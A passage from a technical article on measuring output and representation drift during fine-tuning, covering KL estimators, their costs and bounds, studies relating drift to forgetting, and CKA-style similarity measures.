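| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When drift is small, getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true KL takes about 40,000 draws with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a KL of 0.5, k3 has almost no advantage over k1, and k2 overstates the drift by a quarter.

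Setting negative readings to zero biases an otherwise unbiased estimate, as Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. In Schulman's case with a true KL of 0.005, single k1 draws average about 0.042 when negative values are set to zero, more than eight times the true value.

k3 has no guarantee of lower variance. In the earlier yes-or-no example, where the reverse KL was 0.37, the standard deviation of one draw is 0.66 with k1 and 0.67 with k3.

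k3 can estimate KL very poorly when applied to whole responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The reverse KL was 6.76. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3, and k3 averaged 6.28. The tuned model hardly ever wrote negative reviews, but the base model assigned them a fairly high probability, so *r* is enormous when one appears. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so k3 is less affected by these extreme values when applied token by token.

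Their own estimator still samples the responses, but at each position it computes the exact KL over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. It is unbiased, can't be negative and never has a higher variance than k1. In the film-review test its standard deviation was 0.11, so it needed about half as many samples as k1 for the same precision. The model already computes the full distribution at every position, so this adds little arithmetic. It is the obvious choice for a monitor that has access to both models' full distributions.

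If memory is tight, an intermediate option is to compute the KL exactly on the most likely tokens and estimate the rest. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) take the top *k* tokens under the model named first in the KL, then draw one token from the remainder and weight it by the remainder's total probability. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any *k*. In their RL experiments with *k* = 32, leaving out the remainder barely changed how well the trained model answered questions (42.2% against 42.3%). But those experiments tested training, and a monitor can't safely leave out the remainder. In the example where C disappears, summing over only A and B gives a forward KL of −0.09 instead of 0.60.

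Zhang analyses a different shortcut, which merges all the remaining tokens into one category. This estimate is never negative, but it misses any change within the merged group. Suppose the group holds two tokens. The base model gives each a probability of 0.05, and the tuned model gives them 0.099 and 0.001. The group's total is 0.1 in both models, so the estimate omits the 0.16 these tokens contribute to the true KL. The crudest version has two categories, the token that appears in the response and everything else. When that token is A, its estimate of the drift is 0.005 in the example with C eliminated.

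Schulman also gives a theoretically unbiased formula for estimating forward KL from the tuned model's own samples. But in the same example, 99% of the forward KL comes from draws of C, which the tuned model produces once in 10,000 tries. A thousand draws would usually contain no C and give an estimate of about 0.006. So when forward KL matters most, it has to be estimated from the base model's responses. A related warning appears in the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which says that if the tokens come from any source other than the intended distribution, k3 stays non-negative but estimates neither forward nor reverse KL.

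A monitor never uses the gradients of these estimators, so much of the recent criticism of them doesn't apply to it. That criticism concerns training, where software differentiates the estimators to get an update. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that estimators with the right average value can still have badly biased gradients, and Zhang and Ba found that differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL in the other direction.

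### What a reading costs

Scoring existing text takes one forward pass through each model and no generation. The base model doesn't change, so its pass over a fixed set of responses is only needed once, before training starts, and each later reading takes one forward pass of the tuned model. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation per token as a forward pass, so scoring 1,000 responses of 200 tokens takes about as much computation as training on 67,000 tokens.

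Measuring drift on the new task takes even less compute. Validation loss already requires a forward pass of the tuned model over the held-out examples, so measuring drift adds only a single pass of the base model. Reverse KL takes more, because the tuned model has to generate new responses at every checkpoint and the base model has to score them. In an RL run with a KL penalty, both steps are already part of training.

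Storing the base model's outputs can be a bigger problem than computing them. With 150,000 vocabulary entries at two bytes each, one position takes 300 kilobytes, and the 200,000 positions above take 60 gigabytes. Storing only the top 32 tokens and their probabilities for each position takes about 40 megabytes. With LoRA, nothing needs to be stored. Paula and colleagues got the base model's predictions by running the same model with the adapter switched off, which requires a second forward pass for each reading.

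The base and fine-tuned models' probabilities should come from the same software at the same settings. Zhang notes that text-generation and training programs can give different probabilities even with identical weights, because their sampling settings, rounding and numerical routines differ. An easy test is to measure the base model's drift from itself before the run. Any reading above zero is error that will also affect later readings.

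### What drift on an old task implies

Retention loss is a cross-entropy, and it rises by exactly the forward KL when the base model's predictions match the truth, as the previous section noted. To see what happens otherwise, let *q*(*y*) be the probability that *y* is the right answer to an old-task prompt. Adding and subtracting the average of ln(*b*/*t*) weighted by *b* splits the rise in two:

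$$\underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{b(y)}{t(y)}}_{\text{rise in cross-entropy}}=\underbrace{\sum_y b(y)\ln\frac{b(y)}{t(y)}}_{\text{forward KL}}+\underbrace{\sum_y \big(q(y)-b(y)\big)\ln\frac{b(y)}{t(y)}}_{\text{correction for the base model's errors}}$$

The correction is zero when *q* = *b* and can otherwise be positive or negative. In the earlier example, where the probability of the only right answer rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the correction is −1.56, which outweighs the forward KL of 0.58. Drift on an old task therefore measures damage reliably only where the base model was good.

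Störk shows that the result doesn't depend on the type of network or the training method, and that squared error has an analogous formula. For squared error, the change in loss is half the mean squared change in the outputs, plus a term that multiplies the change in each output by the base model's remaining error. If the base model has no remaining error, any change in its outputs increases the loss.

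Drift also limits how far a test score can move. Let *f*(*y*) be the score of answer *y*, between 0 and 1. The change in the expected score is the sum of (*t* − *b*)*f*. This sum is largest when *f* is 1 for every answer that gained probability and 0 for every answer that lost it, and it then equals the total variation. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL, in either direction. So:

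$$\big|\text{score}_{\text{tuned}}-\text{score}_{\text{base}}\big|\;\le\;\text{total variation}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}}$$

For a test with many prompts, the bound can use the average KL over those prompts under the square root. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a version with the square root of 2 KL, which is twice as loose.

A KL of 0.02 allows the score to change by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.5 the limit is 50 points, and at 2 it reaches 100, so the bound no longer limits the change. These figures are for whole responses, and drift adds up over tokens, which makes the bound much less useful for long answers. A drift of 0.08 per token adds up to 16 over 200 tokens, far above 2. To guarantee a change of at most 10 points on answers of that length, the average drift would have to be no more than 0.0001 per token. The bound is more practical for multiple-choice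 tests, where the answer is a single token.

It also assumes that the model samples its answers from the distributions used to compute the KL. Many benchmarks score the most likely answer instead. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and a wrong answer becomes the most likely, the KL is only 0.0008 and the expected score under sampling falls by 0.02, but the benchmark's score on that question falls from 1 to 0.

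The bound holds in only one direction, so a large KL does not imply a large change in score. A model that rewords every answer but keeps the content the same can have a very large KL and an identical score.

### New-task, old-task or general prompts

Both results require the prompts to come from the old task. Khan and colleagues prove their bound for held-out test prompts and use it to justify predicting forgetting from KL, but in their experiments they measure KL on new-task prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover. Runs A and B have identical drift on the new task but different amounts of damage to the old task, so no such bound can hold for new-task prompts.

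New-task drift might still be informative, because the same weights produce the answers to both kinds of prompt, and a run that greatly changes the answers to one kind may tend to change the others too. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL on the new task tracked forgetting better than the other predictors they tried. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this relationship on two models of 7 and 8 billion weights. On one training set, more drift went with more forgetting of mathematics and instruction-following, but on another, a biomedical one, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so this is weak evidence against the relationship, but it suggests that developers should check it on their own kind of data before relying on it.

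Old-task prompts are the better-supported choice, but the developer has to know which abilities to protect. Old-task drift is most useful for open-ended requests that the base model handled well but that have no answer key, such as summarising a letter or explaining a diagnosis. Retention loss is hard to compute for these requests, so the base model's own responses serve as the reference.

A fixed general probe set is a compromise for monitoring abilities that nobody has listed. Kalajdzievski used the test portion of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for general knowledge. This is convenient, but encyclopedia text contains no refusals, tool calls or conversations, so drift on it is unlikely to reveal much about damage to those. A better probe set for a chat model would contain a mix of the kinds of request its users make, each paired with a response from the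 base model. Paula and colleagues kept their reference set separate from both the training data and the task evaluations. Separation from the training data matters because drift on training prompts is partly a sign of learning.

A single average over a general probe set can hide a failure confined to a few prompts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts are in Thai, and their KL rises to 2 while the other 980 stay at 0.01. The average is about 0.05, the same as if every prompt had a KL of 0.05. Reporting drift separately for each language and type of request requires no extra computation and shows the developer where to run a direct test.

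## Does output drift track capability loss across finished runs?

Finished runs that drifted more have often lost more capability, but the strength of the relationship varies a great deal. It is very strong in a small image-classification experiment, moderate in language models, and weak or absent in several tests by other groups. Much of the relationship reflects a difference between training methods, since SFT runs usually drift further than RL runs and forget more. The bound on score changes holds only for drift on old-task prompts, so the case for measuring drift on new-task prompts rests on these experiments.

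### The experiments behind the claim

Shenfeld and colleagues report that forward KL on the new task's prompts predicts how much a model forgets, regardless of the training method. They call this an "empirical forgetting law" and found it while trying to explain why RL causes less forgetting than SFT.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and GRPO. SFT also needs answers to imitate, so for mathematics they sampled up to 16 solutions per question from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept one correct solution. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the loss directly limited drift. They produced dozens of tuned models by varying the learning rate and other settings, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following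 and coding.

The GRPO models improved on the new tasks with almost no change in their old scores. The SFT models lost more of their old abilities as they improved, and on mathematics even small gains came with large losses. A quadratic function of forward KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

Such a curve still has large errors, typically √0.29, or 54%, of the standard deviation of forgetting. If forgetting varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the curve would typically miss by about 5. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and they point out that the errors average zero. But that is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, whatever causes the errors. Measuring the same models several times would show how much of the scatter is noise.

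The robot experiment used OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights that controls a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained it to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. RL again preserved the old skill better than SFT. They don't report a fit between drift and forgetting for the robot, so this result supports the advantage of RL but provides little evidence about drift as a monitor. Their test of model size also provides little evidence about drift. SFT on chemistry caused forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, but they don't report whether one drift curve fits all three sizes, which a developer would need to know to reuse a drift threshold on a larger model.

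### Digits, clothes and oracle labels

The strongest result comes from a much smaller experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For the digits, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The pretraining labels were drawn at random from these correct options. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. As with language models, many different output distributions could solve the fine-tuning task equally well.

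One experiment compared GRPO, GRPO with a KL penalty, and three versions of SFT. The first SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, the second used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones, and the third used specially calculated "oracle" labels. When forgetting was plotted against forward KL on the digits, all the methods fell on a single curve, with an R² of 0.96. The two arbitrary labellings gave different trade-offs between performance on digits and on clothes, but they followed the same curve.

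The experiment is described as having about 500 runs per method, but only 60 of these are complete runs, one for each combination of 15 learning rates, two learning-rate schedules and either one or two epochs. The rest are checkpoints saved during those runs. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so they add less evidence than separate runs would, and many are not finished models.

The researchers also fitted the same kind of curve to other possible predictors:

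| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in output probabilities, root of summed squares | 0.56 |
| Change in activations, root of summed squares | 0.55 |
| Change in activations, summed absolute values | 0.52 |
| Weight change, summed absolute values | 0.34 |

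This is good evidence that output drift beat weight distance in this setting. But the comparison pools the training methods, so a measure that follows a different curve for each method scores badly even if it works well within one. Shenfeld and colleagues say this is why activation changes did poorly. The lower-ranked measures might therefore work better for a developer who always uses the same method than they did in this comparison.

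The table also omits the most important alternative monitors, which are validation loss, retention loss and drift on the old task. The researchers could easily have measured these here, since the old task was a known set of clothing images. They concentrated on new-task drift because a large language model has too many old tasks to list. That is a fair reason, but a sample of old-task material might have predicted forgetting better.

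All these curves were fitted after the fact, and R² was computed on the same points. A quadratic has only three coefficients, so overfitting is probably a minor problem with this many points. A bigger problem is that the curve applies only to this network and these tasks. A developer cannot use the digit experiment to predict how much forgetting to expect at a KL of 0.5 in Qwen, so each new setting needs its own calibration runs.

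The oracle labels come closest to a causal test. Of all perfectly accurate labels, they stay closest to the base model's predictions. To construct them, one sets the base model's probabilities for wrong answers to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the base model gives each even digit a probability of 0.19 and each odd digit 0.01 for a picture of a 4. The oracle labels are spread evenly over the five even digits, whereas the simplest SFT labelling always uses the digit 0.

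Training on oracle labels preserved clothing recognition better than RL did at the same accuracy on digits. In another test, an SFT model trained on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The harm from SFT therefore depends heavily on the choice of labels. But oracle labels also require only small changes to the weights, because they agree with most of what the network already predicts. The oracle experiment shows that choosing labels close to the network's existing predictions reduces forgetting, but it doesn't show that output drift is the cause.

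### Forward KL predicts, but the theorem concerns reverse KL

RL seems to drift less because it learns from the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four training methods. Two trained on the model's own answers (on-policy) and two on fixed answers. In each pair, one method learned from both right and wrong answers and the other only from right ones. Both on-policy methods drifted less for the same gain in accuracy and retained more of the old abilities, so learning from wrong answers did not explain the difference.

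They also prove a theorem about why this happens. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each update moves the model towards its own current distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. This target has the smallest reverse KL from the current model of any distribution that puts no probability on wrong answers. Under certain conditions, repeating the step leads to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest reverse KL from the base model. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

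The theorem has no comparable result for forward KL, which was the best predictor of forgetting. Suppose the base model answers A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1, where A and B are right and C is wrong. One tuned model keeps the ratio of A to B, as the theorem suggests RL would. Another always answers B, as it might after SFT on one person's answers.

| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
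|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the balance | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Always says B | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 1.19 | 3.94 |

Both measures rank the two models the same way. But forward KL grows without limit as C's probability approaches zero, so a model that never gave a wrong answer would have an infinite forward KL from any base model that sometimes did. Because the theorem describes such a model, it can't explain why forward KL would be low after RL.

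The example also shows how to measure the part of new-task drift that is just learning. Forward KL splits exactly into a part for the change in accuracy and a part for changes among the right answers and among the wrong ones:

$$\text{KL}(b\,\|\,t)=\underbrace{b_R\ln\frac{b_R}{t_R}+b_W\ln\frac{b_W}{t_W}}_{\text{change in accuracy}}+\underbrace{b_R\,\text{KL}_R+b_W\,\text{KL}_W}_{\text{changes within each group}}$$

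Here *b* and *t* are the base and tuned models, and the subscripts R and W stand for right and wrong answers. KL with a subscript compares the two models' probabilities within that group, after rescaling them to sum to 1. The accuracy part is 0.37 for both tuned models. The model that always outputs B has another 3.57 of drift that its gain in accuracy did not require. On a task with checkable answers, a developer can estimate the accuracy part from the two models' scores and subtract it from the total.

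For long responses this correction is usually small. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.3 to 0.8 on every prompt requires a forward KL of only 0.58, while the KL of a whole response can reach the hundreds.

### One alarm level for three tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the law on language models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B on three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. They used GRPO, SFT on answers from a larger Llama model, and "self-SFT", which trains on correct answers that the base model generated before the run. They estimated KL on 100 held-out examples of the new task and measured forgetting as the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

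| | IFEval: KL | IFEval: drop | MMLU: KL | MMLU: drop | Countdown: KL | Countdown: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, self-SFT | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama, SFT | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama, GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen, SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
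| Qwen, GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose a developer sets an alarm at a KL of 60 and counts a drop of 5 points or more as damage. The alarm goes off for Llama trained with GRPO on Countdown, which has a KL of 70.6 but no decline in its other abilities. It misses the same base model after self-SFT on MMLU, which has a KL of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, the largest in the table. Overall, the alarm flags 5 of the 11 damaged models and 1 of the 7 others.

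A lower KL threshold catches more damaged models but causes more false alarms. Catching all 11 damaged models requires a threshold just below 3, because Qwen lost 14 points on other tasks after self-SFT on MMLU with a KL of only 3.0. That threshold also flags 4 of the 7 undamaged models.

The main problem is that a KL of 60 on one task isn't comparable to a KL of 60 on another. Values as high as 1,255 are almost certainly sums over the tokens of long responses, so they partly reflect response length. Within each task, the correlation is much higher than 0.52, at 0.75 for IFEval and about 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. An alarm with a separate threshold for each task could classify 17 of the 18 models correctly, but that figure is optimistic because each threshold is chosen with the task's six results already known.

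Much of the within-task correlation also comes from the difference between GRPO and SFT. In every combination of model and task, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the smallest drop. A developer already knows which method a run used, so drift is useful only if it adds information beyond the method. Across all 18 models, whether a run used GRPO has a correlation of 0.73 with forgetting, which is stronger than KL's. Within a task, KL does better than this label on IFEval (0.75 against 0.51) and MMLU (0.90 against 0.80), but worse on Countdown (0.90 against 0.97).

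Choosing between two SFT runs is a harder test of drift. The table allows six comparisons between self-SFT and SFT, one for each combination of model and task. The run with the higher KL forgot more in only two. Six comparisons are too few to show that drift is useless for this choice, and some of the differences in forgetting are small. But they give a developer no reason to choose an SFT run for its lower drift without testing old abilities directly.

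### Where the correlation weakens or reverses

The results so far come from models learning tasks, whereas *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* looks at models learning facts from documents. The training sets are KUP, with 5,000 invented news reports about changes in the world, and BioASQ, with about 3,200 biomedical documents. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by several methods, then compared KL per token on the training documents with drops in score on IFEval and a mathematics test.

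On KUP all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. On BioASQ three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55, and the other was 0.39. Each correlation was calculated from only six runs. With six independent runs, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9, so none of the eight correlations differs reliably from zero. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the law.

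The same study tests drift more directly by comparing ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning under a fairly strong penalty on KL from the base model, at the same learning rate. If output drift determines forgetting, a penalty that reduces drift should also reduce forgetting. For Qwen-2.5-3B on KUP, the penalty cut the drop in mathematics score from 13.4 points to 1.1. But for Llama on BioASQ, the drop grew from 3.9 points to 7.6 with the penalty. These results make a universal law linking drift to forgetting less plausible, but they don't settle the question because the study doesn't report how much the penalty reduced drift in each case.

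It also found a better way to predict which abilities will suffer. Across seven benchmarks, the scores that had risen most during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, also fell most after fine-tuning. The correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98 for three of the four models and 0.56 for the fourth. For example, post-training had raised Llama's IFEval score from 16 to 85, and fine-tuning on KUP then lowered it by 17 points. Llama's score on MuSR, a reasoning test, had hardly improved in post-training and did not fall. A single drift figure can indicate at most that something may be wrong, not which abilities are affected. The gains from post-training suggest testing instruction-following, mathematics and code first.

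The training algorithm can matter too. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared GRPO with an evolution strategy, which doesn't use gradients. An evolution strategy makes copies of the model (30 here), adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies on the task. It then shifts the model's weights towards the noise in the copies that scored well. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with each method and measured forgetting with HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

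With the evolution strategy, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 iterations, but accuracy on HellaSwag, the old task, kept declining and ended roughly 10% below its best value. KL rose throughout, so higher KL went with lower HellaSwag accuracy. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checkpoints come from successive points in training. Anything that rises steadily during a run, including the number of iterations, will correlate with a steady decline.

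With GRPO, KL had no clear relationship with HellaSwag accuracy, which hardly changed, so there was little forgetting to track. Abdi and colleagues suggest that GRPO's KL penalty prevented continuous drift, but they also describe GRPO as stable over a broader range of KL than the evolution strategy. If so, a narrow range of drift can't explain why accuracy hardly changed, and the same drift reduced accuracy by different amounts under the two algorithms. This contradicts the claim that KL predicts forgetting regardless of training method, though the evidence covers only one model, one new task and one old benchmark.

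A plausible explanation is that random noise changes many weights that have little effect on Countdown. Such changes can alter answers to other prompts without showing up as drift on Countdown. After 500 iterations, the evolution strategy, which caused forgetting, had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO, which didn't. Weight distance predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment, but here it distinguishes the two methods.

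Paula and colleagues measured reverse KL on a fixed reference set instead of on the new task's prompts. They trained their three small models in two task orders, which gave 18 checkpoints. The correlation between drift and average accuracy was −0.68, so models that had drifted further tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 in the reversed order, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with nine checkpoints.

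Even the stronger correlation depends heavily on Gemma, which drifted much further than Qwen and Llama and ended with much lower accuracy. Leaving Gemma out of the original order weakens the correlation from −0.85 to −0.35. Similar levels of drift can also accompany different outcomes. Qwen's KL after the last task was 3.27, close to Gemma's 3.02 after the first, but Qwen averaged 59% accuracy to Gemma's 52% and scored far above its own base model.

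Average accuracy is also a poor measure of capability loss in this experiment because it covers the three tasks the models were trained on, so it mixes learning with forgetting. In the original order, eight of the nine checkpoints scored higher on average than their base models. The study therefore shows that models with more drift tended to perform worse on these tasks, which isn't quite the same as losing old abilities. Paula and colleagues treat KL as a descriptive signal and say that it needs more validation before anyone uses it to set thresholds for intervention.

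### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how widely drift varied across runs. Suppose each unit of KL lowers old-task accuracy by 10 points, and other influences add random variation with a standard deviation of 3 points. If KL varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, the R² is 0.92. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the R² falls to 0.31, although each unit of KL still lowers accuracy by 10 points.

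In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate more than 300-fold, which probably produced a very wide range of drift. A developer is more likely to compare a few sensible settings, and drift will usually correlate less with capability loss across those. Drift may still reveal a badly chosen learning rate but fail to rank the reasonable ones.

A KL penalty can narrow the range in the same way. Chen and colleagues used one in their GRPO runs, while Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without one. But the penalty is unlikely to explain much of the difference. When Chen and colleagues removed it, gains and losses were similar except for Llama models trained on IFEval. And the non-monotonic cases in their table compare two kinds of SFT, neither of which used a penalty.

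Pooling different models or tasks can raise or lower a correlation. Mixing three tasks with different KL scales lowered it in Chen and colleagues' results, while including a model that both drifted and performed badly raised it in Paula and colleagues' study. A correlation from pooled runs is hard to interpret without the figures for each model and task.

The amount of damage may also really differ for the same drift, depending on how the old and new behaviours are related. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a simple mathematical model of this. The model's outputs form two clusters, one for old behaviour and one for new. Let β be the share of probability on the old cluster. If the clusters don't overlap and the new one already has the right shape, the SFT loss on new data is

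$$L(\beta)=\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}+\text{constant}$$

When β falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the first term falls from 1.39 to 0.69. It reaches zero only when the old behaviour has disappeared, so new-task loss keeps improving until then. An RL-style objective whose target includes the old behaviour does not have this problem. It can still disturb the old cluster, but in the paper's model the disturbance shrinks exponentially as the distance between the clusters grows.

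Under this theory, for the same total drift, a run should do more damage to abilities that resemble the new task without being part of it. The theory can't be used to set a drift threshold because it leaves out prompts. It assumes that old and new outputs share one distribution, so making one more likely makes the other less likely, whereas a language model can answer legal questions and still do arithmetic when asked. The theory does suggest that the relationship between drift and damage could vary between new tasks, even with better measurement.

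Some researchers already use KL as a substitute for measuring forgetting. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that combines features of SFT and RL, and cites the forgetting law to argue that the method's low KL means less forgetting. The paper also tests old abilities directly. SFT lowered scores on three benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while the new method changed them by between −1.7 and +2.9 points. These results are good evidence that the method preserves those abilities in Llama-3.2-3B, the model tested. The KL curves add little to that evidence because they come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the paper never compares drift and forgetting in the same model.

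## Measuring drift inside the model

Ranking 48 fine-tuned versions of an image model by CKA, a similarity score for internal activations, gave almost the same order as ranking them by how much old ability they had kept. The same was true of 48 more. The evidence from language models is thinner and less favourable. In one experiment, the model that had changed most of three, as measured by CKA, had become much better at mathematics than its base model. Measuring representation drift requires no labels and little storage, but the results depend heavily on the metric, the probe set and the mix of training methods.

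### Distances, angles and CKA

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. Each list is usually thousands of numbers long. To compare two models, a developer runs both on the same probe set and takes one list per prompt at a given layer, often the one for the last token. Storing 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of 1,000 prompts takes about 8 megabytes per layer, far less than storing full output distributions.

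Let X be the table of the base model's activations, with one row per prompt, and Y the same table for the tuned model. The simplest measure is the relative distance ‖Y − X‖ / ‖X‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Embedding drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between a prompt's base and tuned activations, averaged over prompts, so it ignores changes in activation magnitude.

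Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, looks at the relations between prompts instead. If two prompts had similar activations in the base model, CKA depends on whether they still do in the tuned model. After subtracting each column's average from X and Y, the linear version is

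$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

This equals the cosine between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, one for each model. Each table holds the dot product of every pair of prompts in that model. The cosine ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four prompts have the activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the base model. Fine-tuning could change them in several ways:

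| Change | Relative distance | Embedding drift | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number doubles | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Every number changes sign (a half-turn) | 2.00 | 2 | 1 |
| Every number rises by 1 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 1 |
| The second neuron shrinks to a tenth | 0.40 | 0 | 0.97 |
| The first neuron shrinks to a tenth | 0.80 | 0 | 0.28 |

For the fourth row, the calculation is

$$\frac{8^2+0.2^2}{\sqrt{8^2+2^2}\,\sqrt{8^2+0.02^2}}=\frac{64.04}{65.97}=0.97$$

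### What CKA ignores

CKA ignores rotations and overall scale by design. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare networks trained from different random starting points, which can hold the same features in different neurons. Reordering the neurons is a kind of rotation (counting reflections as rotations) and does not change what a network can compute. CKA is still sensitive to other invertible linear changes, such as stretching some directions more than others. A measure that ignored all invertible linear changes would give every full-rank set of activations the same score whenever a layer had at least as many neurons as there were prompts.

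This reasoning is weaker for fine-tuning. The tuned model starts with the base model's neurons in the same order, so there is no reordering to undo. The layers that take the activations as input may not have changed either. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) points out that if the output layer is frozen, every change in the outputs comes from the activations entering it, and both rotation and scale matter. Suppose a frozen output layer answers yes when the first number is positive. The half-turn changes the first prompt's answer from yes to no and the second's from no to yes, yet CKA is still 1.

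An exact half-turn is unlikely in practice. A shift shared by all prompts is more plausible, for example if training makes a model more likely to refuse any request. CKA misses such a shift because it subtracts the averages. Plain distance has the opposite weakness, because it counts a rotation as drift even if the later layers have adapted to it and the outputs are the same.

CKA also gives little weight to directions in which prompts differ only slightly. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to the squaring in the formula. In the example, the first neuron has four times the variance of the second and therefore sixteen times the weight. A model could lose a rare but important distinction with hardly any effect on the score. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a test in which researchers removed such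 directions from a model's activations. The CKA score was still high after accuracy had fallen by over 15 percent.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA often tracked differences in behaviour poorly, while an older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, did consistently well. Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. It is more sensitive than CKA to moderate changes, but it would still fail to detect the half-turn.

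CKA scores from different studies are hard to compare. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that variants of CKA give different values on the same data. Some variants report the angle whose cosine is CKA, which turns 0.97 into 0.25 radians. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, add that absolute values are not comparable across probe sets. An alarm threshold of 0.9 therefore means little unless the implementation, layer and prompts are also given.

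### Ranking 96 CLIP runs

The best evidence for CKA as a monitor comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can classify images without special training by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuning it on one set of categories usually makes it worse at others.

In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) trained CLIP's image encoder to classify satellite images (EuroSAT) and pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pets). The 48 core runs, of six epochs each, covered both datasets, full fine-tuning and LoRA, four learning rates and three random seeds. Retention was the tuned model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a general image test, as a percentage of CLIP's original accuracy. After settling the analysis, Xia trained 48 more models on textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB) to check the conclusions.

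The study compared four signals: CKA averaged over the network's 12 layers, embedding drift, relative weight change and change in attention entropy. Attention entropy is high when the network spreads its attention evenly over an image and low when it concentrates on a few patches. The probe set was a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with retention.

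| Signal | 48 core runs | 48 held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Embedding drift | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 |
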